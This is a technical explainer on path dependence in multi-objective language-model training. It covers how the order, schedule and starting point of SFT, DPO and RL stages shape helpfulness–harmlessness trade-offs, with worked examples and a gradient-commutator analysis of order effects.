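# Path dependence in how multi-objective training settles value trade-offs

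## What does it mean for training to settle a trade-off between values?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour is shaped by training, in which an algorithm adjusts the network's billions of parameters in small steps that lower a loss or raise a reward. Developers want the model to act on several values, usually some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, which sometimes conflict. For example, a user who asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix may want to prevent an accident or to cause harm, and a complete answer would help with either. A model's value trade-off is how much of one value it gives up for another when they conflict.

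The trade-off between values results from training, which runs in stages, and developers don't set it directly. Each training objective is a loss or reward that pushes the model towards one value. The trade-off is path-dependent if the same data and objectives would produce a different balance among values when applied in another order, on another schedule or to another initial model. Hebbar and Hubinger, in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022), use the term for any sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of training.

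### The stages of training

Most developers disclose little about their curriculum, the plan for which data and objectives are used when, for how long and how strongly. An exception is *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which documents the training of six open models from first step to last. Each stage starts from the checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, that the previous stage produced.

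Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model learns to predict the next token of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers; the largest K2-Horizon model saw 15.1 trillion tokens. The training objective at this stage doesn't specify any values, though the text is full of people expressing them. Midtraining continues on document-style text, before developers train the model to act as an assistant. The K2 Team used about 1.9 trillion tokens at this stage, covering long documents, reasoning, coding and records of AI agents at work. Developers can also use midtraining to shape a model's values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a "model spec", the text in which a developer describes how its model should behave.

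In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. The loss is the negative log-probability of each example response given its prompt, so any values the model learns come from the examples. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model on each of two popular datasets, neither of which was meant to teach views on immigration, and then asked it about immigration. After training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the probability of a neutral stance rose by 0.38. After training on Alpaca, a synthetic set of task instructions, the probability of a neutral stance barely changed, while the probability of supporting immigration rose by 0.15.

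Preference optimisation works from comparisons. Each item holds a prompt, a response that an annotator preferred and one that the annotator rejected. The older method first trains a reward model to predict such judgements and then applies reinforcement learning: the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone, this can drag the model a long way from sensible text in pursuit of score. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, and maximise

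average reward − β × KL(model, reference policy).

The reference policy is a fixed copy of the model, normally taken at the start of the training stage. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how differently two models spread probability over possible responses, and β sets the penalty per unit of divergence. The optimisation problem has an exact solution, which direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses to do without the reward model. DPO trains the model to favour the preferred response over the rejected one more strongly than the reference policy does. As before, a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference policy.

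Developers also use reinforcement learning for tasks where a program can check the outcome. For its largest model, the K2 Team trained five experts this way and merged their weights into a single model. One of the experts was trained on following instructions and abstaining from answering.

The order of these training stages is less fixed than the usual diagram suggests. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 went through SFT, reinforcement learning, SFT and reinforcement learning again. The largest K2-Horizon model went through reinforcement learning first and SFT last. The smallest alternated between mathematics and coding, because the mathematics recipe alone had left the model's outputs with too little variety. The K2 Team made these choices for performance and stability, by its own account, and any effect on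 the balance of values was a by-product.

### Weighted sums and the Pareto frontier

A developer with two objectives can train on both at once, or on one after the other. The joint method is easier to reason about. Give helpfulness a weight w and harmlessness the remaining 1 − w, add the weighted rewards together and maximise the sum. Take four possible models with invented scores out of ten:

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
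|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 |
| B | 7 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 9 |
| D | 6 | 6 |

B is better than D on both values, so there is no reason to choose D. A, B and C make up the Pareto frontier, the set of achievable models that can't be improved on one value without getting worse on another. Their weighted scores are 4 + 5w for A, 7 for B and 9 − 5w for C. B therefore scores highest when w is between 0.4 and 0.6, A when w is above that range, and C when w is below it.

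As long as both weights are positive, the model with the highest weighted sum is always on the frontier. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) explain why in *Which Preferences to Train On?*: if another model were better on one objective and no worse on the other, its weighted sum would be higher. But some models on the frontier never have the highest weighted sum. If B is removed from the table, D joins the frontier, because neither A nor C beats it on both values. Yet no weight selects D, which scores 6 whatever w is, while the better of A and C always scores at least 6.5. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) states the general rule that a weighted sum cannot reach the parts of a frontier that bend inwards. It is unclear how much this matters for language models, because a model could answer like A half the time and like C the other half, which would average 6.5 on both values and so beat D.

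The more serious gap for path dependence is that the weights pick out a point on the frontier only if training reaches the optimum. Training moves in small steps and stops when the budget runs out or the developer decides to end it. A run with w = 0.5 should produce B but may well stop at D.

Objectives also improve at different rates. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025), conciseness improved quickly while accuracy needed continued learning, so stopping such a run early would produce a terser and less accurate model than the weights imply. *APEX* (2026), which studies models that combine images and text, gives further reasons why fixed weights do not guarantee balanced progress. Some objectives produce stronger learning signals at a given moment, and some level off sooner.

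Training until the run settles does not fully fix this. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes Pareto-optimal points, where no other model does better on one objective without doing worse on another, from Pareto-critical points, where no direction of movement immediately improves every objective. Every optimal point is critical, but a neural network's loss surface is uneven enough that many critical points may be far from optimal. The paper's convergence theorem for its own method guarantees only a critical point of the weighted loss. Which critical point a run ends at can depend on where it started.

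The weighting can also be hidden inside a reward model. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models trained on helpfulness data, on harmlessness data and on a mixture. The models trained on helpfulness did best on standard helpfulness tests, while those trained on harmlessness did better on adversarial tests that penalise responses which look helpful but are imprecise. Optimising for both put the two tendencies in tension within one reward model, and the downstream language model learns from the resulting compromise.

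### One objective after another

Sequential training is practical because preference data for different values come from different annotators at different times, and a developer who acquires a new dataset would rather add a stage than start again. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2026) studies the simplest version, two rounds of DPO on two objectives, with the second round starting from the model produced by the first.

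This procedure has no w. The relative weight of the two values results from how the second round changes the model produced by the first. The reference policy in the second round is also the model produced by the first, so the penalty discourages departures from that model rather than directly from the original.

A developer has three levers over such a process.

*Order* is the sequence of stages, either helpfulness then harmlessness or the reverse. An order effect is the difference between two models trained on the same data and objectives in different orders.

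*Schedule* covers how long each stage lasts, how strong it is (the learning rate, or β) and when it happens in the run. For example, the K2 Team trained its 7-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens of SFT and its largest model on 330 billion, with an otherwise identical SFT recipe.

The *starting point* is the model as it stands when a training stage begins. Li and colleagues gave two copies of a model different midtraining documents. One set explained a taste for certain cheeses by their affordability, and the other by their Americanness. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese. The copy given the affordability documents went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, while the other took more pro-American political positions. But in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, the effects of midtraining on stories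 about well-behaved or badly behaved AI mostly faded after the model was trained in reasoning, though the documents and later training were of a different kind from those Li and colleagues used.

These factors overlap, because changing the order of two training stages also changes the model each one starts from. An experiment on order therefore has to keep the initial model and the length and strength of each stage the same, and change only the order.

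### Order and ingredients

Models trained on different data can be expected to behave differently, and this is easily mistaken for path dependence. *Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) makes the relevant distinction for history and political institutions. A process is path-dependent if the order of past events matters, and "phat-dependent" (an anagram of "path") if only the set of past events matters, regardless of order.

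Page illustrates path dependence with urns. In the Polya process, an urn starts with one maroon and one brown ball, and each ball drawn at random goes back with another of the same colour. Page shows that this process, a stock example of path dependence, is not path dependent, because the order of the draws doesn't affect what the urn holds. Two maroon draws and one brown leave three maroon balls and two brown in any order. Order does matter if the first draw adds one ball, the second adds two and the third adds four. Drawing maroon, maroon, brown then leaves four maroon balls out of nine, while brown, maroon, maroon leaves seven out of nine, so the odds for the next draw depend on the order of the earlier ones.

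The latest draw counts most in that second urn. Page separates recent path dependence, where only the last stretch of history matters, from early path dependence, where the first few events determine the rest. In training, recent path dependence might mean that the last value taught overwrites the others, and early path dependence that the first value taught persists. Either would show up as an order effect, but someone who wanted to control the balance between values would need to intervene late in the run in the first case and early in the second.

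Page also asks whether history changes only the outcome at a given moment or the long-run equilibrium too. If each draw from an urn adds a ball of the opposite colour, the next draw still depends on past ones, but the urn always drifts back towards equal numbers of each colour. Similarly, two models that differ after short training in opposite orders might converge if both continued training on the same mixture. A difference at one checkpoint is therefore not evidence of a permanent difference, though it would still affect users if developers released the models at that checkpoint.

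Page shows that a decision rule that is optimal in every period cannot depend on history if there is only one optimum, because any two orderings of the same proposals must end in the same best set. By the same reasoning, order would not matter if each stage of training ended at the single best model for the weighted sum of all the objectives introduced so far. Sequential DPO does not meet this condition, because each round optimises only for its own preference pairs. *When Order Affects Performance* (Bednar and Page, 2018) describes a social parallel, tracing path dependence among institutions to behaviour that people carry over from one setting into the next.

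### Measuring a trade-off

The measure that needs the least compute uses preference pairs held out of training. To get the margin for each pair, Bhandari and colleagues take the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, subtract the same difference for the original model, and multiply by β. Preference accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin, with ties counting half, so the original model scores 50% by construction. They always compare with the original model because the reference policy used in training changes between stages, so margins measured against it would not share a scale.

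These numbers are precise, but they measure how a model rates text that somebody else wrote rather than what it would write. They also test each value separately. In the helpfulness and harmlessness datasets that Bhandari and colleagues took from Anthropic, under 1% of prompts overlap, and they found no pair of responses on which the two datasets have opposite preferences. Such a test can show whether a model has kept or lost each preference, but not directly which one prevails when they conflict.

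Another approach is to judge the model's open-ended answers. Bhatia and colleagues asked each checkpoint 550 contested questions on 11 topics, sampled five answers per question, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92% of them. The change in average stance between checkpoints shows when the model's views changed. In their experiments, SFT set most of the model's stance, and standard preference optimisation changed little, largely because the preferred and rejected responses in common datasets express nearly the same values. However, a stance on abortion or climate policy is different from a choice between helping and preventing harm.

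Cases built so that two values cannot both be satisfied come closest to the definition of a value trade-off. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, generated more than 300,000 of them from a list of 3,307 values. One case is about whether an internet provider should charge poor rural customers less, which sets social equity against business effectiveness. Responses are scored on a rubric from 0, strongly opposed to a value, to 6, strongly in favour. On over 220,000 of the cases, at least two of twelve leading models differed meaningfully. The absolute numbers deserve some caution because the scores depend on AI judges, mostly Anthropic's Claude models, and the list of values came from conversations with Claude, but this matters less when comparing two versions of one model under one judge.

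Whatever the instrument, results have to be reported separately for each value, because an average can hide a trade-off. Models A and C in the table above have opposite results, yet both average 6.5. When the K2 Team compared its largest model with its predecessor, K2-V2, on a suite of 88 chat-safety tasks, both averaged 0.901. But the older model scored 0.967 against 0.918 on resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), while the newer one scored 0.800 against 0.637 on answering harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. The two models differ in far too many ways for this comparison to reveal anything about training order, but it shows that a sizeable exchange of caution for helpfulness can leave a headline safety score unchanged to three decimal places. Averages can also hide changes within a single value. Bhandari and colleagues found that a later round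 of training raised the margin on some pairs and lowered it on others, which the average over all pairs concealed.

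## When should the order of objectives make no difference?

Page's argument implies that order cannot matter if every route ends at the same optimum. The simplest case is a strictly convex loss, meaning that a model halfway between any two others always has a lower loss than the average of their losses. Such a loss can't have two lowest points, because the model halfway between them would have a lower loss than either. If the weighted sum of the helpfulness and harmlessness losses is strictly convex, and the last stretch of training minimises that sum completely, the final model is the same whatever came before.

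The convexity condition applies to the sum of the losses, so it does not guarantee that training on them one at a time gives the same result in either order. Suppose a model has one parameter, x, with a helpfulness loss of (x − 1)² and a harmlessness loss of (x + 1)². Minimising their equally weighted sum gives x = 0 from any start. Minimising helpfulness and then harmlessness gives x = −1, and the reverse order gives x = 1, even though both losses are strictly convex. The second stage removes the effect of the first because its loss does not include the first objective.

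A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters. But average reward minus the KL penalty is strictly concave (the equivalent of strict convexity for a quantity to maximise) in the probabilities that a model gives to its responses, so only one set of probabilities maximises it. The formula for those probabilities shows what happens when one training stage follows another.

### How stages add up

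Fix one prompt, and write π(y) for the probability of response y and r(y) for its reward. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, derives the optimum with a Lagrange multiplier. Adding a little probability to response y changes the objective at the rate

r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − β.

At the optimum this rate must be equal for all responses, or the model could gain by moving probability from one response to another. So log(π/π_ref) must equal r/β plus a constant, which gives

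π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the probabilities still need rescaling to add up to one. Training multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and grows faster when β is small. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) has a short proof that no other policy does as well. The objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence from this optimum, so any other policy gives a lower value.

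Now run two stages. The first has reward r1, penalty β1 and the initial model π0 as its reference, and ends at π1 ∝ π0 · exp(r1/β1). The second has reward r2 and penalty β2, and takes π1 as its reference. It ends at

π2 ∝ π1 · exp(r2/β2) ∝ π0 · exp(r1/β1 + r2/β2).

The two rewards are added together, so reversing the order gives the same model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) treats the reference policy as a prior belief, the reward as evidence and the trained model as the updated belief. In this view, the order makes no difference because updating on two independent pieces of evidence leads to the same belief whichever comes first.

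The formula also shows that a sequence of stages implicitly weights each reward in proportion to 1/β. In the ideal case, the balance between values therefore depends on the strengths of the stages, not on their order.

### A worked example

In this example, the model has three possible responses to the earlier question about household chemicals: a blunt and complete answer, a balanced one that leaves out the riskiest details, and a refusal. The rewards below are invented, the initial model gives all three responses equal probability, and β is 1 throughout.

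| | Blunt | Balanced | Refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmlessness reward | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| **Probability after training on:** | | | |
| Helpfulness alone | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Harmlessness alone | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Both in either order, updating the reference | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Both, keeping π0 as reference, helpfulness last | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
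| Both, keeping π0 as reference, harmlessness last | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

We can check the third row of probabilities by starting from the model trained on helpfulness. The harmlessness stage multiplies its probabilities by exp(0) = 1, exp(1.5) ≈ 4.48 and exp(2) ≈ 7.39, which gives about 0.67, 1.10 and 0.67. Dividing by their total gives 0.27, 0.45 and 0.27.

The average helpfulness reward starts at 1.0, rises to 1.58 after the helpfulness stage and falls back to 1.0 after the harmlessness stage. It also ends at 1.0 if the harmlessness stage comes first. A later stage that undoes an earlier gain is therefore not evidence of an order effect, which can be detected only by comparing the final models from the two orders.

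In such a comparison, each objective also has to keep its own β when the order changes. Suppose the developer always uses β = 0.5 in the first stage and β = 1 in the second. With helpfulness first, the final probabilities are 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. With harmlessness first, they are 0.06, 0.47 and 0.47. These results differ because each run doubles the weight of a different objective, so the gap is not an order effect.

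### The choice of reference

Order independence requires the developer to update the reference between stages. If π0 remains the reference in the second stage, the second objective contains r2, β2 and π0 but not r1. Its only optimum is π0 · exp(r2/β2), and the first stage affects only where the search begins. The last objective therefore determines the outcome, as the bottom two rows of the table show. The penalty even speeds the loss of the first objective, because any lasting effect of the first stage counts as a departure from π0.

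Removing the KL penalty has a similar effect in theory. A stage that maximises reward alone ends with the model always giving the response that scores highest on that stage's objective, so the example model would always be blunt or always refuse, depending on which objective came last. It would never give the balanced response, although that has the highest total reward. This case matters in practice because recent work has generally dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026).

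Bhandari and colleagues ran sequential DPO with a reference model that changed between rounds. In theory, the order of objectives should therefore make no difference, but the final margins still differed when they swapped the order.

### Published versions of the result

Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025) prove the composition result for a family of methods that includes DPO in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*. They wanted to measure how much each preference dataset contributes to a model without training a model on every combination of datasets. They show that, at the exact optimum, training on a dataset changes the relative log-probability of two responses by an amount that doesn't depend on the reference model. These changes add up, so the final model depends only on which datasets the developer used, not on their order.

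We can therefore calculate where the sequence would end without running it. We train one model on each dataset, multiply the models' probabilities for a response, and divide by the initial model's probability once for every dataset after the first. In the example, multiplying the "helpfulness alone" and "harmlessness alone" rows and rescaling gives 0.27, 0.45 and 0.27 again.

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same algebra to combine models as they generate text. The method trains one model per objective from a common reference, raises each model's probabilities to the power of a chosen weight, and multiplies the results. Under a KL penalty, this targets the optimum for the weighted sum of the rewards. With weights of one half, the example gives 0.30, 0.39 and 0.30, which is milder than the result of the two full stages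 because each reward counts half as much.

Shi and colleagues also prove that no such method can work in general without a suitable penalty. In their counterexample, two rewards are highest for different responses, and one of two other responses is a good compromise. The penalty keeps some probability on these other responses. Without it, each model puts all its probability on the response its reward scores highest, so neither model's probabilities indicate which of the other two is the good compromise.

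Tamine and colleagues point out that sequential training can differ from training on the pooled data even when the order makes no difference. Suppose annotators for two datasets of equal size both prefer response A to response B 80% of the time. DPO on the pooled data fits a preference of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Training on the datasets in sequence, in either order, multiplies the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%, because it counts the agreement twice. In a test on a model with 135 million parameters, Tamine and colleagues found that sequential and pooled training ranked 1.3% to 3.0% of held-out pairs differently.

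### Where the assumptions fail

The result holds if every stage reaches its optimum, the network can express that optimum, the rewards are fixed before training begins, and training samples enough different responses to find the good ones.

Order can still make no difference when training stops early. If every stage covered half the distance to its optimum, measured in log-probabilities, each reward would count half as much, whatever the order. Order can matter when the distance covered depends on where the stage began. For models combined at decoding time, Shi and colleagues bound the loss caused by errors in the models' log-probabilities by 2 · exp(C) · L, where L is the largest such error and C limits the models' divergence from the reference. The bound therefore guarantees a small loss from small errors only when the models stay near the reference.

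Ackermann and colleagues tested the formula with one objective, summarising Reddit posts. In theory, k stages with the same reward and an updated reference model are equivalent to one stage with penalty β/k. In their experiments, no single β did as well as updating the reference model. A 1-billion-parameter model beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with updates and 62.2% without. They attribute this to long training between updates, which moves the model to regions where the reward model is more accurate. If they are right, the training path affects the outcome even when the objective stays the same.

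For some preference data, no optimum exists. In *Sequential Preference Optimization*, Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran DPO on four artificial preferences in turn, each for responses that contained a particular marker. The preferences don't conflict, so ideal stages would have kept all four markers. Instead, the markers appeared in 10.7%, 1.3%, 0% and 99.7% of responses, in order of training. One likely reason is that the preferred response always contained the current marker, so DPO could keep lowering its loss by widening the gap between preferred and rejected responses without limit. The result of such a stage depends on when the developer stops it. Lou and colleagues' remedy, which adds a share of the earlier rewards to each later stage, kept every marker in at least 64.7% of responses. With ideal stages, the same remedy would create an order effect, because it would count earlier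 objectives more than once.

Tamine and colleagues found much smaller departures when they trained four small models on up to nine sources of preference data in three orders. Changing the order moved the models' preferences at most twice as much as retraining in the same order with a different random seed. But all nine sources came from one dataset, UltraFeedback, and their preferences were based on the same overall scoring, so this was a mild test of whether order matters when values conflict.

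The second assumption, that the network can express the optimum, treats each response to each prompt as having its own adjustable probability. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their analysis. A real network shares its parameters across prompts, so a harmlessness stage also changes answers to prompts outside its data. The helpfulness and harmlessness datasets that Bhandari and colleagues used share almost no prompts, so the harmlessness data do not determine an optimum for nearly all the helpfulness prompts. The model's behaviour on those prompts depends on how the network generalises from its current state.

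Developers often collect preference data from the model that an earlier stage produced, so the later reward can also depend on the order of training. In the example, suppose annotators compare pairs of responses drawn at random from the current model. With the initial model, 22% of pairs set the balanced response against the refusal. After the helpfulness stage only 4% do, so a harmlessness reward model would have about a fifth as much evidence on how those two compare. If harmlessness comes first, the scarce comparison is between the blunt and balanced responses, which make up 5% of pairs. When data is limited, the order therefore determines which part of the second reward is least reliable. Unlimited data would remove the problem as long as every comparison appeared sometimes.

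Exploration matters most when β is small. With β set to 0.1 for both stages of the example, the formula puts 99% of the probability on the balanced response in either order. But reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model produces. After the helpfulness stage, the balanced response has a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so a harmlessness stage that sampled 10,000 responses would probably never produce it, and the model would stay blunt. If the harmlessness stage comes first, the balanced response has a probability of about 1 in 150 afterward, so the helpfulness stage would easily sample it. The first objective can therefore lock in, which is early path dependence in Page's sense, whereas keeping the original reference produces recent path dependence.

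Updating the reference over several gentler stages can help, because each stage makes good responses more common before the next one samples them. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) gives a guarantee of this kind, but the guarantee is vacuous if the good response starts with a probability of zero. Zhao notes that language models rarely assign exactly zero, though the probability of a whole response can be extremely small. DPO on a fixed dataset avoids sampling from the model, but exploration then depends on the variety of responses in the preference pairs, as *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) argues. If no pair contains a balanced response, neither order of training directly teaches the model to prefer one.

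## Why does gradient training depend on order at all?

In the ideal case, order makes no difference because each stage adds a fixed amount to the relative log-probabilities of responses. Gradient training usually differs because each stage pulls the parameters towards values that suit its own loss, and the pull is stronger when the parameters are further from those values. In the earlier one-parameter example, the second stage ran to convergence and erased the effect of the first. When stages stop sooner, the result depends on both objectives and on the starting point.

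### Two losses and one parameter

Call the parameter θ. Loss A is ½θ², which is lowest at 0, and loss B is ½(θ − 1)², which is lowest at 1. Their equally weighted sum is lowest at 0.5. Suppose each stage shrinks the distance to its own target by a factor ρ, so ρ = 0.1 describes a long stage that leaves only a tenth of the distance. Stage A then takes θ to ρθ, and stage B takes it to 1 − ρ(1 − θ). From a starting point θ0, the two orders end at

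A then B: 1 − ρ + ρ²θ0

B then A: ρ − ρ²(1 − θ0)

The gap between them is (1 − ρ)², regardless of where the run began. It is close to zero for very short stages and approaches 1, the whole distance between the two targets, as the stages get longer. The starting point has a weight of ρ² in both orders, so longer stages make the result depend less on the starting point and more on the order.

A developer can also split each stage into short blocks and alternate them, keeping the total training on each loss the same. The table gives the endpoints for θ0 = 0.5.

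| Schedule | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A then B | 0.625 | 0.905 |
| B then A | 0.375 | 0.095 |
| 10 blocks of each, A first | 0.513 | 0.557 |
| 10 blocks of each, B first | 0.487 | 0.443 |
| 100 blocks of each, A first | 0.501 | 0.506 |
| 100 blocks of each, B first | 0.499 | 0.494 |

Alternating brings the final value close to the joint optimum and nearly removes the order effect. Starting at 0.5 makes this schedule look slightly better than it is, because 0.5 is already the joint optimum. From a start of 3, 100 alternating blocks end at 0.53 or 0.52, depending on the order, when ρ = 0.1, but at 1.13 or 1.12 when ρ = 0.5. Only more training can remove the influence of the starting point; alternating doesn't.

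Something similar can happen in language models. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) study DPO followed by SFT. They prove that for some datasets the final model's combined loss stays a fixed amount above the best achievable, regardless of how long each stage lasts or how the developer weights the two losses. The proof uses a simplified model and doesn't establish that such datasets are typical. Their remedy is to choose one objective at random before each step, with probabilities equal to the desired weights. Each step then follows the weighted sum on average, and they prove that training converges to the chosen trade-off. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, their alternating methods raised the win rate on preference data by up to 31% over sequential training.

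### The general formula

A real model has billions of parameters, so the slope of a loss is a long list of numbers called the gradient, g. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as one parameter increases. Each step of gradient descent subtracts ηg from the parameters, where η is the learning rate, or step size. The Hessian, H, is a table that gives how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each parameter increases, so it measures the curvature of the loss.

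Consider one step on A followed by one step on B. The first step takes the model to θ0 − ηg_A. This move has changed the slope of B, which is now roughly g_B − ηH_B g_A, so the second step ends at about

θ_AB ≈ θ0 − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A.

In the reverse order the last term is η²H_A g_B, and the rest is the same. Subtracting one from the other gives the formula that Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, proves for smooth losses:

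θ_AB − θ_BA = η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B) + O(η³).

O(η³) stands for a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as η³ as the steps get smaller. The quantity in brackets is the Lie bracket, or commutator. It compares how much a step on A changes the slope of B with how much a step on B changes the slope of A.

In the two-loss example, g_A is θ0, g_B is θ0 − 1, and both Hessians are 1. The bracket is θ0 − (θ0 − 1) = 1, so the formula gives a gap of η². This matches the earlier result, (1 − ρ)², because a single step with learning rate η shrinks the distance to the target by the factor ρ = 1 − η. The match is exact because these losses have constant curvature, which makes the remainder zero.

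The bracket is zero if the two losses depend on separate parameters. It is also zero if neither loss has curvature, since each step then adds a fixed amount to the parameters.

*Commute Your Domains* (Rukhovich, Podolskiy and Piontkovskaya, 2025) had earlier used the same bracket to study when a model should train on each kind of data. Its equations show two reasons order can matter for bowl-shaped losses like the two above. The bowls can have their lowest points in different places, as in the example. They can also be steep in directions that don't line up, and then order matters even if they share a lowest point. *Commutator Memory* (2026) starts from the same formula to read traces of training from a language model's weights.

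The bracket is a direction in parameter space, so to find which value an order favours, we take its dot product with the gradient of a target loss E. A negative result means that A then B gives the lower loss on E, and a positive result means that B then A does. In the example with θ0 = 0.5, the dot product is 0.5 when E is loss A and −0.5 when E is loss B, so each loss ends lower when its own stage comes last. If E represents one value, a developer could choose an order based on its effect on that value.

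When there are more parameters, training on an objective last does not always favor it. Rukhovich and colleagues plot two losses for which, in some regions, the same reordering would lower both, whereas in the example, changing the order lowers one loss but raises the other.

### Predicting the better order

Sweeney tested the formula on groups of three datasets, two to train on and one as the target. For each group, Sweeney used the bracket at the starting point to predict the better order, then trained in both orders on the same batches and compared the losses on the target. Guessing would pick the better order half the time. The SFT test used task categories from an instruction dataset, and the DPO test used subsets of the UltraFeedback preference data, both on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. A third test continued next-token training of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on text from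 different sources, such as legal documents and code.

| Steps on each dataset | SFT | DPO | Next-token training (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.1% | 98.9% | 93.0% |
| 20 | 73.1% | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| 50 | not reported | not reported | 65.3% |

The bracket's high accuracy after one step is good evidence that it is the source of small-scale order effects. On one set of Llama groups, the bracket was right 93.6% of the time, while a simpler rule was right 77.5% of the time. The simpler rule puts last the dataset whose gradient is most closely aligned with the target's. Recency therefore explains much of the effect, but curvature matters too.

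The effect also grows with the learning rate, roughly in line with the theory. On the Llama model, the average difference in target loss was 0.0003 at a learning rate of 0.001 and 0.0024 at 0.003. Tripling the learning rate increased the difference by a factor of 7.6, compared with the factor of 9 expected from a pure η² effect.

The language model experiments mostly trained only two weight matrices in the final layer, about 1% to 2% of the parameters. When Sweeney extended training to the last eight layers of the Llama model, accuracy was 80.9%. The datasets also differed in task or subject, and none of the tests involved a trade-off between values.

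Sweeney also used the pairwise predictions to rank whole sequences. With three training datasets, the method found the best of the six possible orders in 87.5% of trials. In 1.5% of cases the pairwise preferences were circular (A better before B, B before C, and C before A), mostly where the order made little difference.

A real stage of training has thousands of steps, and the two-loss example shows how inaccurate a local formula can be over that many. Shrinking the distance to a tenth of its starting value with many small steps requires the number of steps times η to be about 2.3. Treating the whole stage as a single step of that size gives a predicted gap of 2.3², or 5.3, while the true gap is 0.81. The prediction has the right direction but is more than six times too large. In a network, the curvature changes during training, so the direction can be wrong as well.

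In a longer test, Rukhovich and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on equal parts English and Russian, then ran 4,000 steps with more of one language and 4,000 with more of the other. The model generally ended up better at the language whose share rose last and worse at the other. The bracket correctly predicted the direction of these changes from three of four starting checkpoints, but predicted their size poorly. The changes were about 1% of the loss or less.

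### Optimisers with memory

The formula assumes that the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter updates, uses each gradient once and then discards it. Developers usually fine-tune language models with optimisers such as AdamW, which keep running averages of past gradients. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, shows that this memory makes the local effect of order proportional to η instead of η². The difference is considerable at small learning rates, because dividing η by 10 divides an η² effect by 100 but an effect proportional to η by only 10.

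The simplest optimiser of this kind uses momentum. It keeps a running average m of the gradients, updates it to βm + (1 − β)g with each new gradient g, and moves the parameters by −ηm. Each gradient therefore acts a little at a time over many steps. After K steps, the gradient from step r has a total weight of 1 − β^(K−r+1), so early gradients have had more effect than late ones. Without memory, every gradient would have the same weight, and the terms proportional to η would cancel when we compared two orders.

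The two-loss example shows this if we take one step on each loss, with β = 0.9, θ0 = 0.5 and a running average that starts at zero. The first gradient has a total weight of 0.19 and the second 0.10. The gap between training on A then B and training on B then A is now −0.09η + 0.01η². With η = 0.01, that is about −0.0009, compared with +0.0001 for plain gradient descent. The effect is nine times as large and now favours the first loss, because training stops before the second gradient has had its full effect. A running average with β = 0.9 spreads a gradient over roughly ten steps, so in a stage of thousands of steps, the usual advantage of the last objective would outweigh this advantage of the first.

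Sweeney measured the change on a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model by varying the learning rate, η. The order effect scaled as η^1.988 without momentum and η^0.998 with it. When the momentum's memory lengthened in inverse proportion to η, the exponent returned to 1.960. This supports memory as the explanation, because none of the three optimisers had AdamW's other main feature, the rescaling of each parameter's step.

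The memory effect occurs within short windows of training. The effects can accumulate if every window has the same order, but they partly cancel if a developer reshuffles the data at random between windows. Even random shuffling adds enough noise to obscure small differences. Sweeney compared two mixtures of mathematics and code, using 25 different shuffles of each. At the two higher learning rates, a comparison based on one shuffle of each mixture had the opposite sign to the average result 33% and 44% of the time. An experimenter who trains only once in each order therefore can't tell a small order effect from shuffling noise.

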